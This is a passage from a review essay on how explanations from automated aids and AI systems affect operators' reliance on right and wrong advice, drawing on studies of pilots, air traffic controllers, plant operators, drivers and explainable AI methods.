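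Mercado's experiment gives the clearest estimate of how much it helps to explain why. Operators correctly accepted a plan 11 percentage points more often, and correctly rejected one 12 points more often, when they saw the reasons as well as the plan. In the second nuclear experiment, operators rated their own situation awareness higher when spoken messages reported the cause of an equipment failure as well as the failure. But reasons did little for the NASA pilots, who already had a probability, or for convoy operators who could already see both routes.

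The results for "what next" vary most. Projections helped people understand the supply robot, including the reasons for its actions. In Mercado's experiment, showing projections and uncertainty together helped people reject bad plans. But in a route-planning experiment that Bhaskara reviews, people who also saw predicted consequences used more fuel than those who saw only the agent's reasons. Uncertainty needs to be considered separately from prediction, because showing it improved decisions about the uncrewed vehicles but did not improve people's understanding of the robot.

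Bhaskara noted in 2017 that nobody had tested Chen's suggestion that "what" and "what next" are enough under time pressure. The NASA experiment comes close to testing it. One of its displays had that combination, and the pilots, who were pressed for time, checked the same amount when they also received reasons. But every recommendation was the best available, so the reasons could not help pilots catch a bad one. A proper test would include some wrong advice and compare four displays on the same task: "what" alone, "what" with "why", "what" with "what next", and all three together.

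## When do explanations lead operators to accept wrong advice?

In Mercado's experiment, students rejected more of the agent's bad plans when the display also showed the agent's reasons and uncertainty. But in many other experiments, explanations made people more willing to accept advice whether it was right or wrong.

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that someone or something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour that depends on trust, but also on workload, self-confidence and the time available. Calibrated trust matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds its capabilities, and distrust falls short of them.

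An operator's trust can be about right on average but too coarse to guide a particular decision. For example, an operator who knows that an aid is right nine times out of ten still has to decide whether its current advice is right. Lee and See also consider how sharply a person's trust distinguishes capable automation from incapable automation, and whether that trust applies to particular functions and modes or to the whole system.

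### The engine that was not on fire

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to miss problems the system does not flag, without checking other evidence. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka calls following a wrong prompt a commission error and missing an unflagged problem an omission error.

The best-known commission error comes from a simulator study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*. The cockpit displays resembled those of a Boeing 747-400. During the flight, the alerting system falsely indicated an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that they could check five other indicators of a fire, and these did not support the message. Aviation Today reported that virtually all the pilots shut the engine down.

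In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They already knew the rule, so teaching it to them again would probably not have helped. Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to falsely remember seeing the signs they would have expected with a real fire, so an operator's own account is poor evidence of whether the operator checked.

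Pilots have good reason to act quickly on a fire message, since ignoring a real fire could be disastrous, but automation also seems to affect their decision. Aviation Today describes a separate study in which 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with paper checklists.

Skitka compared people with and without an automated aid more directly. Eighty students tracked a moving target while responding to gauges and points on a map, and half of them had an aid that announced events. The students with the aid knew the instruments were always right and the aid sometimes was not. They missed 41% of the events the aid failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. When the instruments contradicted the aid's prompt, they followed the prompt 65% of the time. They still responded correctly to more events overall than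 students without the aid, 89 out of 100 compared with 84, because the aid was usually right.

Overtrust does not fully explain these errors, because the students underestimated the aid's accuracy. On average, they thought about 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%. They may have relied on it too much because following a prompt takes less effort than reading a gauge.

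### Explaining why an aid makes mistakes

In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) found that explaining why an automated aid might err made people trust and rely on it more, even when the trust was unwarranted. Participants looked at slides of terrain and decided, with the aid's help, whether a camouflaged soldier was present. They trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err.

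An explanation like this can correct unfair distrust of a good aid, but it can also make people too forgiving of a bad one. It covers why the aid makes errors in general, but may not help them recognise an error on the slide they are viewing.

Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, found something similar when they asked 48 people with little experience of AI writing assistants to write a cover letter with one. One group watched a video on how to use the assistant, while the other group's video also explained how it worked. The researchers planted spelling and grammar mistakes in some of the assistant's suggestions. People who had learned how it worked understood it better and found it easier to use, but they tended to accept more of the flawed suggestions, and their letters contained more grammatical errors. The researchers had predicted the reverse, and a pilot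 study with eight people had suggested the same, so the effect needs testing on a larger group.

### How an explanation can change the errors but not the score

Suppose an AI system advises a person on 100 yes-or-no decisions and is right about 80 of them. The person alone would be right about 70. Suppose also that an explanation makes the person more likely to accept advice, whether it is right or wrong.

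| | Advice alone | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (out of 80) | 70 | 76 |
| Wrong advice accepted (out of 20) | 12 | 18 |
| Wrong advice rejected (out of 20) | 8 | 2 |
| Correct decisions | 78 | 78 |

The last row adds right advice accepted and wrong advice rejected to give the number of correct decisions, since with only two options, rejecting the wrong one means choosing the right one. The team makes 78 correct decisions with or without the explanation, more than the person alone but fewer than the machine alone. With the explanation, the person accepts right advice six more times and wrong advice six more times. If accepting wrong advice does more harm than rejecting right advice, as it might when a pilot is advised to shut down a healthy engine, the explanation has made the team less safe.

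To beat the machine, people must reject more wrong advice than right advice:

team's score − machine's score = wrong advice rejected − right advice rejected

This gives 8 − 10 = −2 without the explanation and 2 − 4 = −2 with it.

A more reliable machine would make the same explanation look helpful. If the machine were right 95% of the time and people accepted the same percentages of right and wrong advice, the explanation would raise the team's score from about 85 to about 91. But people would catch only 10% of the wrong advice with the explanation, compared with 40% without it. Researchers therefore need to report separately how people respond to right advice and to wrong advice.

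*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

### Advice from AI systems

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2020) tested explanations from AI systems that were about as accurate as their users. About 100 people in each condition judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence score were right 89% of the time, better than either alone. Highlighting the words behind the AI's answer did not improve on this (88%).

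That average combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer improved decisions when the answer was right and made them worse when it was wrong. On the book reviews, the explanation helped even when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people could easily see those mistakes themselves.

Language models can write a fluent argument for almost any answer, whether or not the argument reflects how the model reached that answer. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and most also saw a written explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations did not significantly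 change people's accuracy. People followed the AI significantly more often with the neutral explanation than with the prediction alone, and further analysis suggested that much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. The extremely persuasive style increased reliance less than the neutral one.

Explanations can also raise people's confidence without improving their answers. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people tried to work out the missing panel in visual patterns. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation, and could change their answer at each stage. The explanation was either text from a language model or a map of the important parts of the image. Accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after the AI's answer and was 49% after the explanation. Confidence rose only after the explanation,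 from 3.6 to 3.8 on a five-point scale.

In Mishra and colleagues' own experiment, 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations improved people's accuracy by leading them to accept more of the right advice. As in the example with the more reliable machine, accuracy rose even though people got no better at spotting the wrong advice.

These experiments used members of the public, short tasks, and language models that are no longer the newest. A more accurate model would give wrong advice less often, but people would also have fewer chances to learn to recognize its mistakes.

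### When checking is easier than solving

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that most tasks do not allow easy verification. A pilot can quickly check on a chart whether a runway is long enough, but may have to compare every airport to check whether one is the best choice.

Cohen and colleagues found results that fit this argument when they moved from puzzles to LSAT questions, with 20 people in each condition. The AI, ChatGPT-5, correctly answered about 60% of the questions they selected.

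| What people saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The AI's explanations helped with both right and wrong advice, and only the people who saw them did better than the AI alone, though they still failed to correct more than half of its mistakes. A reader can compare a verbal argument with the question on the page, while checking a description of a visual pattern may mean solving the puzzle again. However, the puzzle explanations came from a different model, and nobody measured how easy either kind was to check. The experts' explanations also concerned verbal arguments but helped much less. They came from the earlier study by Bansal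 and colleagues, who had written a plausible argument for each wrong answer, which may have made the errors harder to catch.

How much time an explanation saves depends on the task. At four words a second, a 60-word explanation takes 15 seconds to read. Bansal and colleagues found that people needed about a minute for an LSAT question and 17 seconds for a review. Reading the explanation could save time on the LSAT question, but on the review it would take almost as long as the task itself.

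### Showing doubt and disagreement

The best evidence for displaying uncertainty comes from a study of pilots. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested an aid that used a neural network, a system that learns from data, to help pilots detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 simulated approaches. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others saw its confidence, updated continually. Pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

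Confidence scores have been less effective in other settings. People solving Cohen and colleagues' puzzles corrected 37.5% of the AI's errors when they saw its probabilities and 16.2% when they read its explanations, but the differences between conditions were not statistically significant. Probabilities did not improve overall accuracy on the LSAT questions. A high probability can also discourage people from checking, as it did with the pilots who used NASA's landing-site planner.

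Another approach is to show evidence against the advice. Bansal and colleagues tested a display that also highlighted the best evidence for the opposite answer when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often, but those who correctly doubted it still had to find the right answer, and the accuracy of the human-AI team did not improve significantly.

People may also read too much into agreement between estimates. The car-price AI combined one estimate based on photographs with another based on the car's specifications, and Mishra and colleagues showed both to some participants. Participants followed the advice more often when they saw that the estimates agreed, but seeing a disagreement made no difference. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was equally accurate in both cases, so ignoring the disagreement did no harm, but agreement was no reason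 to trust the advice more. In a system where disagreement does signal errors, people might learn to use it, especially if the display explained what it meant.

*Show me the evidence* (2026) compares explanations of an AI's verdict with explanations of its uncertainty in a fact-checking task. People found written explanations especially helpful when the AI's advice was correct or its confidence was high, which is when they least need a warning.

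A confidence score takes only a moment to read, while a counter-argument roughly doubles the reading. Designers can limit the extra reading by showing counter-arguments only when confidence is low.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried to make people think before they accepted an AI's suggestion. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked which ingredient they would replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, with or without a confidence score. Others had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

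When the AI was wrong, people who were shown its suggestion right away followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people using the designs that encouraged thinking. But people with no AI chose the right ingredient in 49% of these cases, compared with 27% with the thinking designs and 8% with immediate explanations. Across all meals, people were almost equally accurate with the two kinds of AI support, at 57% and 56%. This implies that the thinking designs also led people to reject some good advice. The three thinking designs (deciding first, waiting and clicking) did not differ significantly, and adding a confidence score to the explanation did not significantly improve on the explanation alone.

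An explanation can persuade people to abandon a correct answer they have already chosen. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people chose an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion. When the AI's wrong answer came with a text explanation, people without AI experience switched to it in 73.3% of the cases where their first choice was right. People with AI experience changed a correct answer most often when they saw a bar chart, in 59.0% of cases. These descriptive figures cover only part of the data, so they show that the problem can occur but only roughly how often.

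Operators who decide before seeing the AI's advice take as long as they would without the AI, plus the time to read the advice. A 30-second wait adds 50 minutes to 100 decisions.

### Training people or giving them fewer decisions

Teaching people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong advice in Skitka's experiment with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Those who learned about commission and omission errors followed an average of 2.6 out of six wrong prompts, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. Such teaching takes time before the task but adds none during it. Neither adding the word "Verify" to every prompt nor having a second crew member helped, and none of the three measures reduced omission errors. The students took the test soon after the training, so the experiment cannot show whether the benefit would last through months of routine work.

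Cohen and colleagues took answers they had already collected and applied a rule that accepted the AI's answer when its most probable option was far enough ahead of the next one, and otherwise kept the person's answer. On the visual puzzles, this would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. The rule could also save time by leaving people fewer decisions, but nobody has worked under it. It would also let through any mistake the AI made with high confidence. In each of Bansal and colleagues' two sets of reviews, the AI was wrong about seven of the 25 low-confidence examples and one of the 25 high-confidence ones, and under a similar rule nobody would have checked the high-confidence mistake.

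## Do controllers, plant operators and drivers need different explanations?

Four conditions limit what an explanation can do for an operator: the time available, the operator's training, whether they can check the machine's work, and who bears the consequences if the machine is wrong. A driver whose car is about to brake for a pedestrian may have only a second to take in an explanation, while a designer can make someone wait 30 seconds for an AI's advice about a meal.

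| | Air traffic controller | Plant operator | Driver of a partly automated car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Usually seconds to minutes | Seconds to hours | Often a second or two |
| Training | Long and specialised, with a licence | Specific to the plant | A driving licence, often with nothing on the automation |
| Can the person check the machine's work? | Usually, against the traffic on the radar | Partly, through instruments | Partly, by watching the road, but not what the sensors detect |
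| Who is in danger? | People aboard the aircraft | Plant staff and neighbours | The driver, passengers and other road users |

An airline pilot has training comparable to a controller's but, like a driver, is also in personal danger.

### What a controller needs to know about a proposal

Controllers of high-altitude traffic normally keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. A conflict-resolution tool projects the aircraft's paths forward, finds pairs that will come too close, and proposes a remedy, such as turning one of them 15 degrees to the right. To judge the proposal, the controller needs to know which aircraft will turn and when, how far apart the two will pass, and whether the turn will cause a problem with a third aircraft. A developer fixing the tool needs to know about its data and internal calculations, but these would rarely help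 a controller decide whether to accept the proposed turn.

Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, asked controllers to think aloud while watching two experimental agents direct simulated traffic. Both agents marked the "relevant aircraft", the traffic that limited what they could safely do with a selected flight. These markings helped the controllers spot poor judgement. For example, one agent, Hawk, treated a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one as a risk. The difference in speed was only 12 knots, which closes the gap by one nautical mile every five minutes, and the controllers dismissed the risk.

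The other agent, Falcon, also displayed its plans for all the aircraft involved. The controllers saw the benefit of complete plans but found them harder to interpret. Even when they understood an agent, they did not always trust it, because they often thought its decisions fell short of good controlling. These findings are preliminary and observational, so they do not measure how reliably controllers would catch an agent's mistakes.

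*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), which concerns a simulated copy of UK airspace, likewise expects agents to show their plans, since planning is part of a controller's basic training. It also suggests telling controllers the smallest change in conditions that would have altered an agent's decision. For example, an agent might report that it would have left an aircraft on course if another had been 1,000 feet higher.

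### Should advice match the controller's own style?

Controllers solve the same conflict in different ways, so a safe proposal can still look wrong to a particular controller. In the European project MUFASA, 16 controllers received what they thought was a computer's advice, but some of the proposals were disguised replays of their own earlier solutions. They accepted these replays more often than other solutions and responded to them faster. TU Delft's *MUFASA 2* reports that they still rejected 61 of 256 replays, or 24%.

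In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn studied 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees, to learn why controllers accept or reject automated advice. One possible reason was that controllers are inconsistent in how they solve conflicts. Ten of the 14 solved a repeated conflict the same way all four times by at least one of the researchers' definitions, but only six always redirected the same aircraft. Controllers also said they preferred advice from a human. Trainees said a more detailed diagram helped them understand the computer's advice, but it made little difference in the simulations.

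The later MAHALO project compared the effects of matching advice to the controller's style with the effects of explaining it. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues tested 34 controllers and analysed the results of 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. The researchers used these solutions to produce "personal" advice, which imitated that controller, and "group" advice, which imitated the controllers as a whole. A third kind, "optimised" advice, did not draw on the controllers' habits and aimed to keep aircraft apart with the smallest detour.

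Four to six weeks later, the controllers supervised an agent that handled routine traffic and proposed a turn when it found a conflict. The simplest display showed the new heading as a line. The second added a solution space diagram, which marks in red the headings and speeds that would bring the aircraft too close to another. The third also included a text explanation of the proposal, including how far apart the aircraft would pass. Each controller saw every combination of advice and display for two conflicts, making 18 runs.

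| Conflict | Advice with higher agreement ratings | Advice with lower agreement ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, first | Optimised | Personal and group |
| Italy, second | No significant overall difference | No significant overall difference |
| Sweden, first | Personal and optimised | Group |
| Sweden, second | Personal and group | Optimised |

Personal advice was therefore not consistently better. It also imitated each controller only roughly, because the researchers had too little data to train a reliable model of each one. They instead built the advice from patterns in six solutions to each conflict, and most controllers had varied their solutions. The optimised advice also differed between the countries, aiming for the aircraft to pass about 7 nautical miles apart in Italy and 10.5 in Sweden.

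This distance seemed to matter a great deal. In the second Italian conflict, controllers who normally left about as much space as the optimised advice changed the passing distance by a median of zero when they saw the fullest display, while those with different preferences changed it by a median of 2.6 nautical miles.

The choice of display had no significant overall effect, though controllers tended to respond less favourably when they were shown more information. Westin and colleagues suggested that controllers who can see the planned distance can also see that they would have chosen a different one. They argued that explanations should help controllers make informed decisions, even if this leads them to disagree with the advice. But the experiment did not vary whether the advice was safe, so it cannot show whether explanations helped controllers tell good advice from bad. The controllers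 also met each conflict nine times, so an explanation may have told them little new by the later runs.

Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management*, concluded that the benefits were highest when advice closely matched the controller and came with little explanation. The results were mixed and too weak to support this as a general rule. There is better support for two of their narrower guidelines, which are to adapt the advice to the controller's preferred separation distance and to concentrate explanations on cases where the system and the controller differ. Controllers will probably want to check even well-matched advice. CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems* reports that controllers in MAHALO were open to using the system but reluctant to rely on its proposals without inspecting them first.

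### How much explanation can a busy controller use?

Experienced controllers may prefer a solution without an explanation because they can compare it with their own. In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, by Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 11 experts and 10 students saw solutions from a program that searches many possible sets of flight paths. The plain display showed the chosen paths and the instructions to give. A heat map also marked safe and dangerous areas from the program's search. A storyboard showed the solution step by step, along with an alternative and what would happen if the controller delayed.

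All 11 experts preferred the plain display, mainly because it let them decide faster. Six of the ten students also preferred it, while three chose the heat map and one chose the storyboard. The plain display resembled tools that controllers already use, so familiarity may explain some of its appeal. Both experts and students thought the fuller displays could help in training, where a student has time to ask why one solution is better than another.

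A designer can offer both kinds of explanation by matching the detail to the time available. *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces* (Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to an assistant that suggests the order in which aircraft should use the runway at Alicante airport in Spain.

| What the controller sees | Intended reading time |
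|---|---|
| Overview of expected traffic | Under 5 seconds |
| A change in the order and its main reason | Under 10 seconds |
| The data behind the change | Under 1 minute |
| A log of all changes, after the shift | 1 to 5 minutes |

The main reason is very short, giving the time at which the aircraft should use the runway and, if the order has changed, which aircraft it now follows or precedes. Controllers click for the underlying data when traffic is calm. The controllers had tried only early prototypes, so the reading times are design targets. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a similar approach. Instructors and controllers can replay each step of an agent's decisions after an exercise, but the designers consider this too much detail for routine work.

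### Showing plant operators the limits of the process

MAHALO's solution space diagram comes from ecological interface design, which researchers developed largely for industrial plants. An ecological display shows the physical limits on a process, so that operators can diagnose even faults that nobody foresaw. It mainly explains the process that the automation controls, whereas most of the explanations described so far concern the automation's decisions.

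Kim Vicente's thesis, *Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design*, bases ecological interfaces on the abstraction hierarchy, which describes a system at several levels. For a hot-water tank, the top level is its purpose, such as supplying enough water at the right temperature. Below that are the mass and energy balances that make this possible, then processes such as heating and pumping. The lowest levels describe the state and location of each pump and valve. An operator who sees that the supply is falling can work down through these levels to the cause.

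Many plants leave operators to make these connections themselves. *Evaluating control room interface design and automation in petrochemical operations* reviewed displays at three refineries and found that none helped operators make decisions. The displays supplied data, which the operators had to combine.

#### A tank that fills too slowly

The mass balance of a water tank is a simple example of what a display can combine:

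change in mass = water flowing in − water flowing out

Suppose 10 kilograms flow into a tank each second and 8 flow out. The tank should gain 2 kilograms a second, or 120 in a minute. The level gauge shows a gain of only 60, so 60 kilograms are missing.

On a conventional display, the two flows and the level might all be within their normal limits, so no alarm would sound. An ecological display could show the expected rise in level beside the measured one, which would make the gap obvious. Its designer would not have to anticipate a leak, because any loss of water would make the measured rise smaller than expected.

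The display doesn't show the cause, since a faulty gauge could produce the same gap. The operator can close both valves to investigate. If the level then falls, the tank is probably leaking. If it stays steady, a faulty instrument or a leak elsewhere in the pipework is more likely. This reasoning takes time and some knowledge of physics, which plant operators often have and drivers in an emergency do not.

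#### Comparison with conventional displays

*Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* describes a six-month comparison of two displays for a simulated heating and pumping plant, one based on ecological principles and the other a more traditional diagram of pipes and instruments. People started up, adjusted and shut down the plant and dealt with routine and unusual faults. The study's length is useful because a new display may look better or worse than it is until people get used to it.

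In laboratory comparisons of the two kinds of display, people have generally detected faults faster and diagnosed them more accurately with the ecological one. However, they seem to need some theoretical knowledge to benefit fully, and a balance calculated from poor measurements can mislead them. Showing physical limits also doesn't reveal what the automation is about to do, so operators still need information like the indications of automatic activity that helped the nuclear crews when shown beside the equipment.

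### What should a car tell its driver?

In Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), *Why did my car just do that?*, 64 students drove a simulator that braked automatically for hazards such as debris or a pedestrian. They did all the steering. About a second before the car braked, a voice gave one of three messages, or the car braked without a message:

- how the car was acting: "Car is braking"
- why it was acting: "Obstacle ahead"
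- both: "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead"

In Wiener's terms, Koo and colleagues' "how" is closer to "What is it doing?"

The students liked "why" alone best. Those who heard a reason, with or without "how", rated the car as more intelligent, helpful, dominant and reliable overall. The combined message aroused the most negative feelings but led to the safest driving. Students who heard it ran over the edge of the road an average of 1.1 times, compared with 2.8 for those who heard only "how". Hearing only the reason ("Obstacle ahead") made no measurable difference to driving compared with hearing no message.

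The effect on safety appeared in only one of six measures. The message did not significantly affect collisions, speeding, missed stop signs, traffic light violations or driving time. The drivers were all under 30, and each group had only 16 people. The result is a good reason to test safety separately from preference, but it is not enough evidence to decide how a warning should be worded.

Koo and colleagues thought the combined message might have caused anxiety by giving drivers too much to process. They suggested using both parts in safety-critical situations and the reason alone in others. But the combined message is long for an emergency. At two and a half words a second, it takes nearly three seconds to say, and a car at 65 miles an hour travels about 270 feet in that time. A designer could try a shorter combination, such as "Braking, obstacle", which Koo and colleagues did not test.

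The timing of an explanation may matter as much as its wording. DBusiness, in *report trust in autonomous cars increases when vehicles explain actions before executing*, quotes Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan, whose team found that explanations increased trust only when the car gave them before it acted. The finding concerns trust, which can rise without people driving more safely.

#### Knowing which part of the driving is still yours

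Drivers may have steered poorly after "Car is braking" because they misunderstood how much the car was controlling, a mistake that matters in any partly automated car. The simulator controlled only the brakes, but Koo and colleagues suspected that the message made drivers feel the car was in charge and pay less attention to steering. Nobody asked the students who they thought was responsible, so this is a guess.

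Pilots misunderstand their automation even after weeks of training, whereas someone can buy or rent a partly automated car without any lesson on what it does. Javaux's account of how pilots forget conditions they rarely encounter suggests that driving the car may not teach people its limits. A driver whose car follows the lane around nearly every bend could come to expect it to do so around all of them, and might discover the exception only when the car fails to turn.

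Short warnings also rely on what the driver already knows. Drivers who hear "Obstacle ahead" can infer that the car is about to brake only if they know it can brake automatically. Koo and colleagues had told their students about the automatic braking and what the alerts meant. A driver who hadn't been told might take the same words as an instruction to swerve.

### Which needs are the same everywhere?

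Controllers and drivers both need to know what the machine is about to do while they can still respond, and plant operators need the same when automation runs the process. All of them need reasons that refer to the world outside the machine, such as a converging aircraft, missing water or an obstacle, because they can check these against other evidence. They also need to know which tasks the machine has taken over and which are left to them, because they are unlikely to do a task they believe the machine is doing. The evidence for this last need is largely indirect.

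How much detail an explanation should include depends more on the operator's time and training than on the industry. A controller can use a replay when reviewing a shift, but it would be a distraction during the shift. A plant operator can use more detail when tracing a slow leak than when facing a burst pipe. Tailoring advice to personal style makes most sense where several solutions are safe and experts have settled preferences, as in air traffic control. It is less useful for a mass balance, which is the same for every operator, or for a driver about to hit something.

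The consequences of a misunderstanding affect how cautious a designer should be about leaving something out of an explanation. Controllers and plant operators can ask colleagues or study a record afterwards, and their employers can require them to learn from it. A driver is often alone, and a driver's misunderstanding can also injure a pedestrian who never agreed to rely on the car. Carmakers can also explain the least during an emergency, so they have the most reason to make the limits of the automation clear before the journey begins.

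## Which lessons from the cockpit apply to explainable AI?

Explainable AI refers to methods and interfaces meant to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Most of these methods explain one output at a time, such as a diagnosis or recommendation. Someone who supervises a system also needs to know what it will do next and where it is likely to fail, as a pilot does with an autopilot.

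### One recommendation, four explanations

Suppose an airliner is flying from Egypt to Hamburg when a power cut closes Hamburg airport. An AI system recommends diverting to Hanover, which has good ground connections to Hamburg and slightly better weather than Berlin. But many other aircraft bound for Hamburg will head for Hanover too, and the system has no data on traffic. Zhang, Feger and colleagues built this scenario in *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) from a pilot's account of a real closure, in which Hanover filled up.

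The table shows what four common methods might produce if the system had learned from data. The sample outputs are invented.

| Method | What it produces | Sample output |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | A score for how much each input contributed to the result | Runway condition +40, ground transport +25, distance −5 |
| Examples | Similar cases from the system's data | Four of the five most similar diversions went to Hanover |
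| Counterfactual | A change in the inputs that would have changed the result | With a dry runway at Berlin, the recommendation would be Berlin |
| Written reasons | An account in ordinary language | Hanover has a dry runway and good trains to Hamburg |

All four give some answer to Wiener's "Why is it doing that?" The counterfactual also helps with "What will it do next?", since the pilot can expect a different recommendation if Berlin's runway dries. But it covers only that change, so the pilot would need another counterfactual to learn what the system would recommend if fuel ran low.

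None of the sample outputs shows that Hanover may be full. A feature attribution divides the result among the system's inputs, so it cannot include a missing one. The similar diversions may come from days when only one aircraft had to divert. Written reasons could mention traffic, but a language model can write a reassuring sentence about traffic without having any data on it.

*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, distinguishes local explanations, which cover one decision, from global explanations, which cover how a system works in general. The most useful explanation for this pilot would be a very short global one: "The system takes no account of other traffic."

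### Pilots with and without recommendations

Zhang, Feger and colleagues tested 32 professional pilots on the Hamburg closure and two other emergencies. Each pilot flew alone in an Airbus A320 simulator with one of four versions of a tablet tool. The simplest version showed a table of nearby airports with each one's runways, weather and the fuel that would remain on arrival. A second version also ranked the airports and recommended up to three once an emergency began.

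The third version, continuous support, highlighted possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, throughout the flight so that pilots could work out in advance where they might go. It made no recommendations. The fourth version gave continuous support during normal flight and recommendations in an emergency. The recommendations came from a hand-tuned scoring formula, not machine learning, but the formula combined so many criteria that a pilot would have struggled to trace the result.

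The researchers told the pilots that the AI used only the information in the table. They then counted how many chose Hanover without considering the traffic there.

| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Airport table only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 |

Only the recommendation-only version differed significantly from the plain table. With eight pilots in each group, the differences among the three AI versions could easily be due to chance. The experiment is therefore fair evidence that a recommendation can draw attention away from a factor the system leaves out, but weak evidence that continuous support prevents this. The highlights also caused some bias. Berlin's slightly wet runway appeared in red, and many pilots found the colour hard to ignore even though they considered the runway safe.

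Zhang and colleagues attribute the results to where the pilots' reasoning started. Pilots given only a recommendation tended to start from the suggested airport and look for objections, while those with continuous support could start from the situation and form their own plan. This was clearest when a passenger had a heart attack over the sea. Pilots with continuous support often had an airport in mind already, and those who also received a recommendation used it as confirmation. They decided an average of 82 seconds faster than pilots who had only recommendations, though the evidence for this difference was weak (p = 0.073). An engine failure just before the pilot had to choose an airport disrupted this planning.

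The pilots' questions also differed from those that most explainable AI methods answer. Seventeen of the 32 wanted to know exactly what the system took into account, such as whether the time to an airport included the approach. Only three asked why it had made a particular recommendation. Thirty said the tool's greatest value was a quick overview of information they would otherwise have had to collect from several places.

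### How explanation became a human factors problem

Researchers were building explanations into AI systems in the 1970s, before the first computerised airliners appeared in the 1980s. MYCIN, a Stanford University program, diagnosed infections by applying rules that medical experts had helped to write. MYCIN's developers, Scott, Clancey and colleagues, argued in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that experts and non-experts would be more likely to accept a program's advice if the program could explain its actions.

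*The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982) shows how doctors could trace MYCIN's reasoning. When MYCIN requested a fact about a patient, the doctor could type "WHY" to see the rule that needed it, and "WHY" again to see the next step in the chain. In one consultation, the chain led from a question about the patient's general resistance to infection, through suppressed immunity and steroid treatment, to the organism causing the illness. The last rule listed three kinds of bacteria that might cause meningitis in a patient taking steroids.

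MYCIN could not explain why steroids made those bacteria more likely, because the rule did not contain the medical reason. Nor could it explain why it checked for meningitis before checking whether the infection was bacterial, because the rule's author had not recorded the reason for that order. Clancey discovered how much was missing when he tried to use the rules to teach medical students. Mumaw similarly complained that pilots were trained to set up a mode but not taught why it existed.

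Later expert systems adapted their explanations to the user's knowledge and goals. Interest in explanation faded from the early 1990s until machine learning revived it in the 2010s. Mueller and colleagues warned that the new methods, like the early ones, focused on a system's inner workings and neglected what its user knew or wanted to do.

Several researchers tried to make explainable AI focus more on its users. Tim Miller, a computer scientist who drew on research into how people explain things to each other, argued that anyone who asks why an event happened wants to know why it happened instead of something else. If a system recommends Hanover to a pilot who prefers Berlin, the pilot therefore needs to know what makes Hanover better than Berlin, not everything in Hanover's favour. Interviews with four experienced pilots in *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit* by Zhang, Liu and Hußmann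 (2021) fit this idea, because reasons seemed most important when the system's advice differed from the pilot's own view. Miller later proposed "evaluative AI", which helps people weigh the evidence for several options without choosing one for them.

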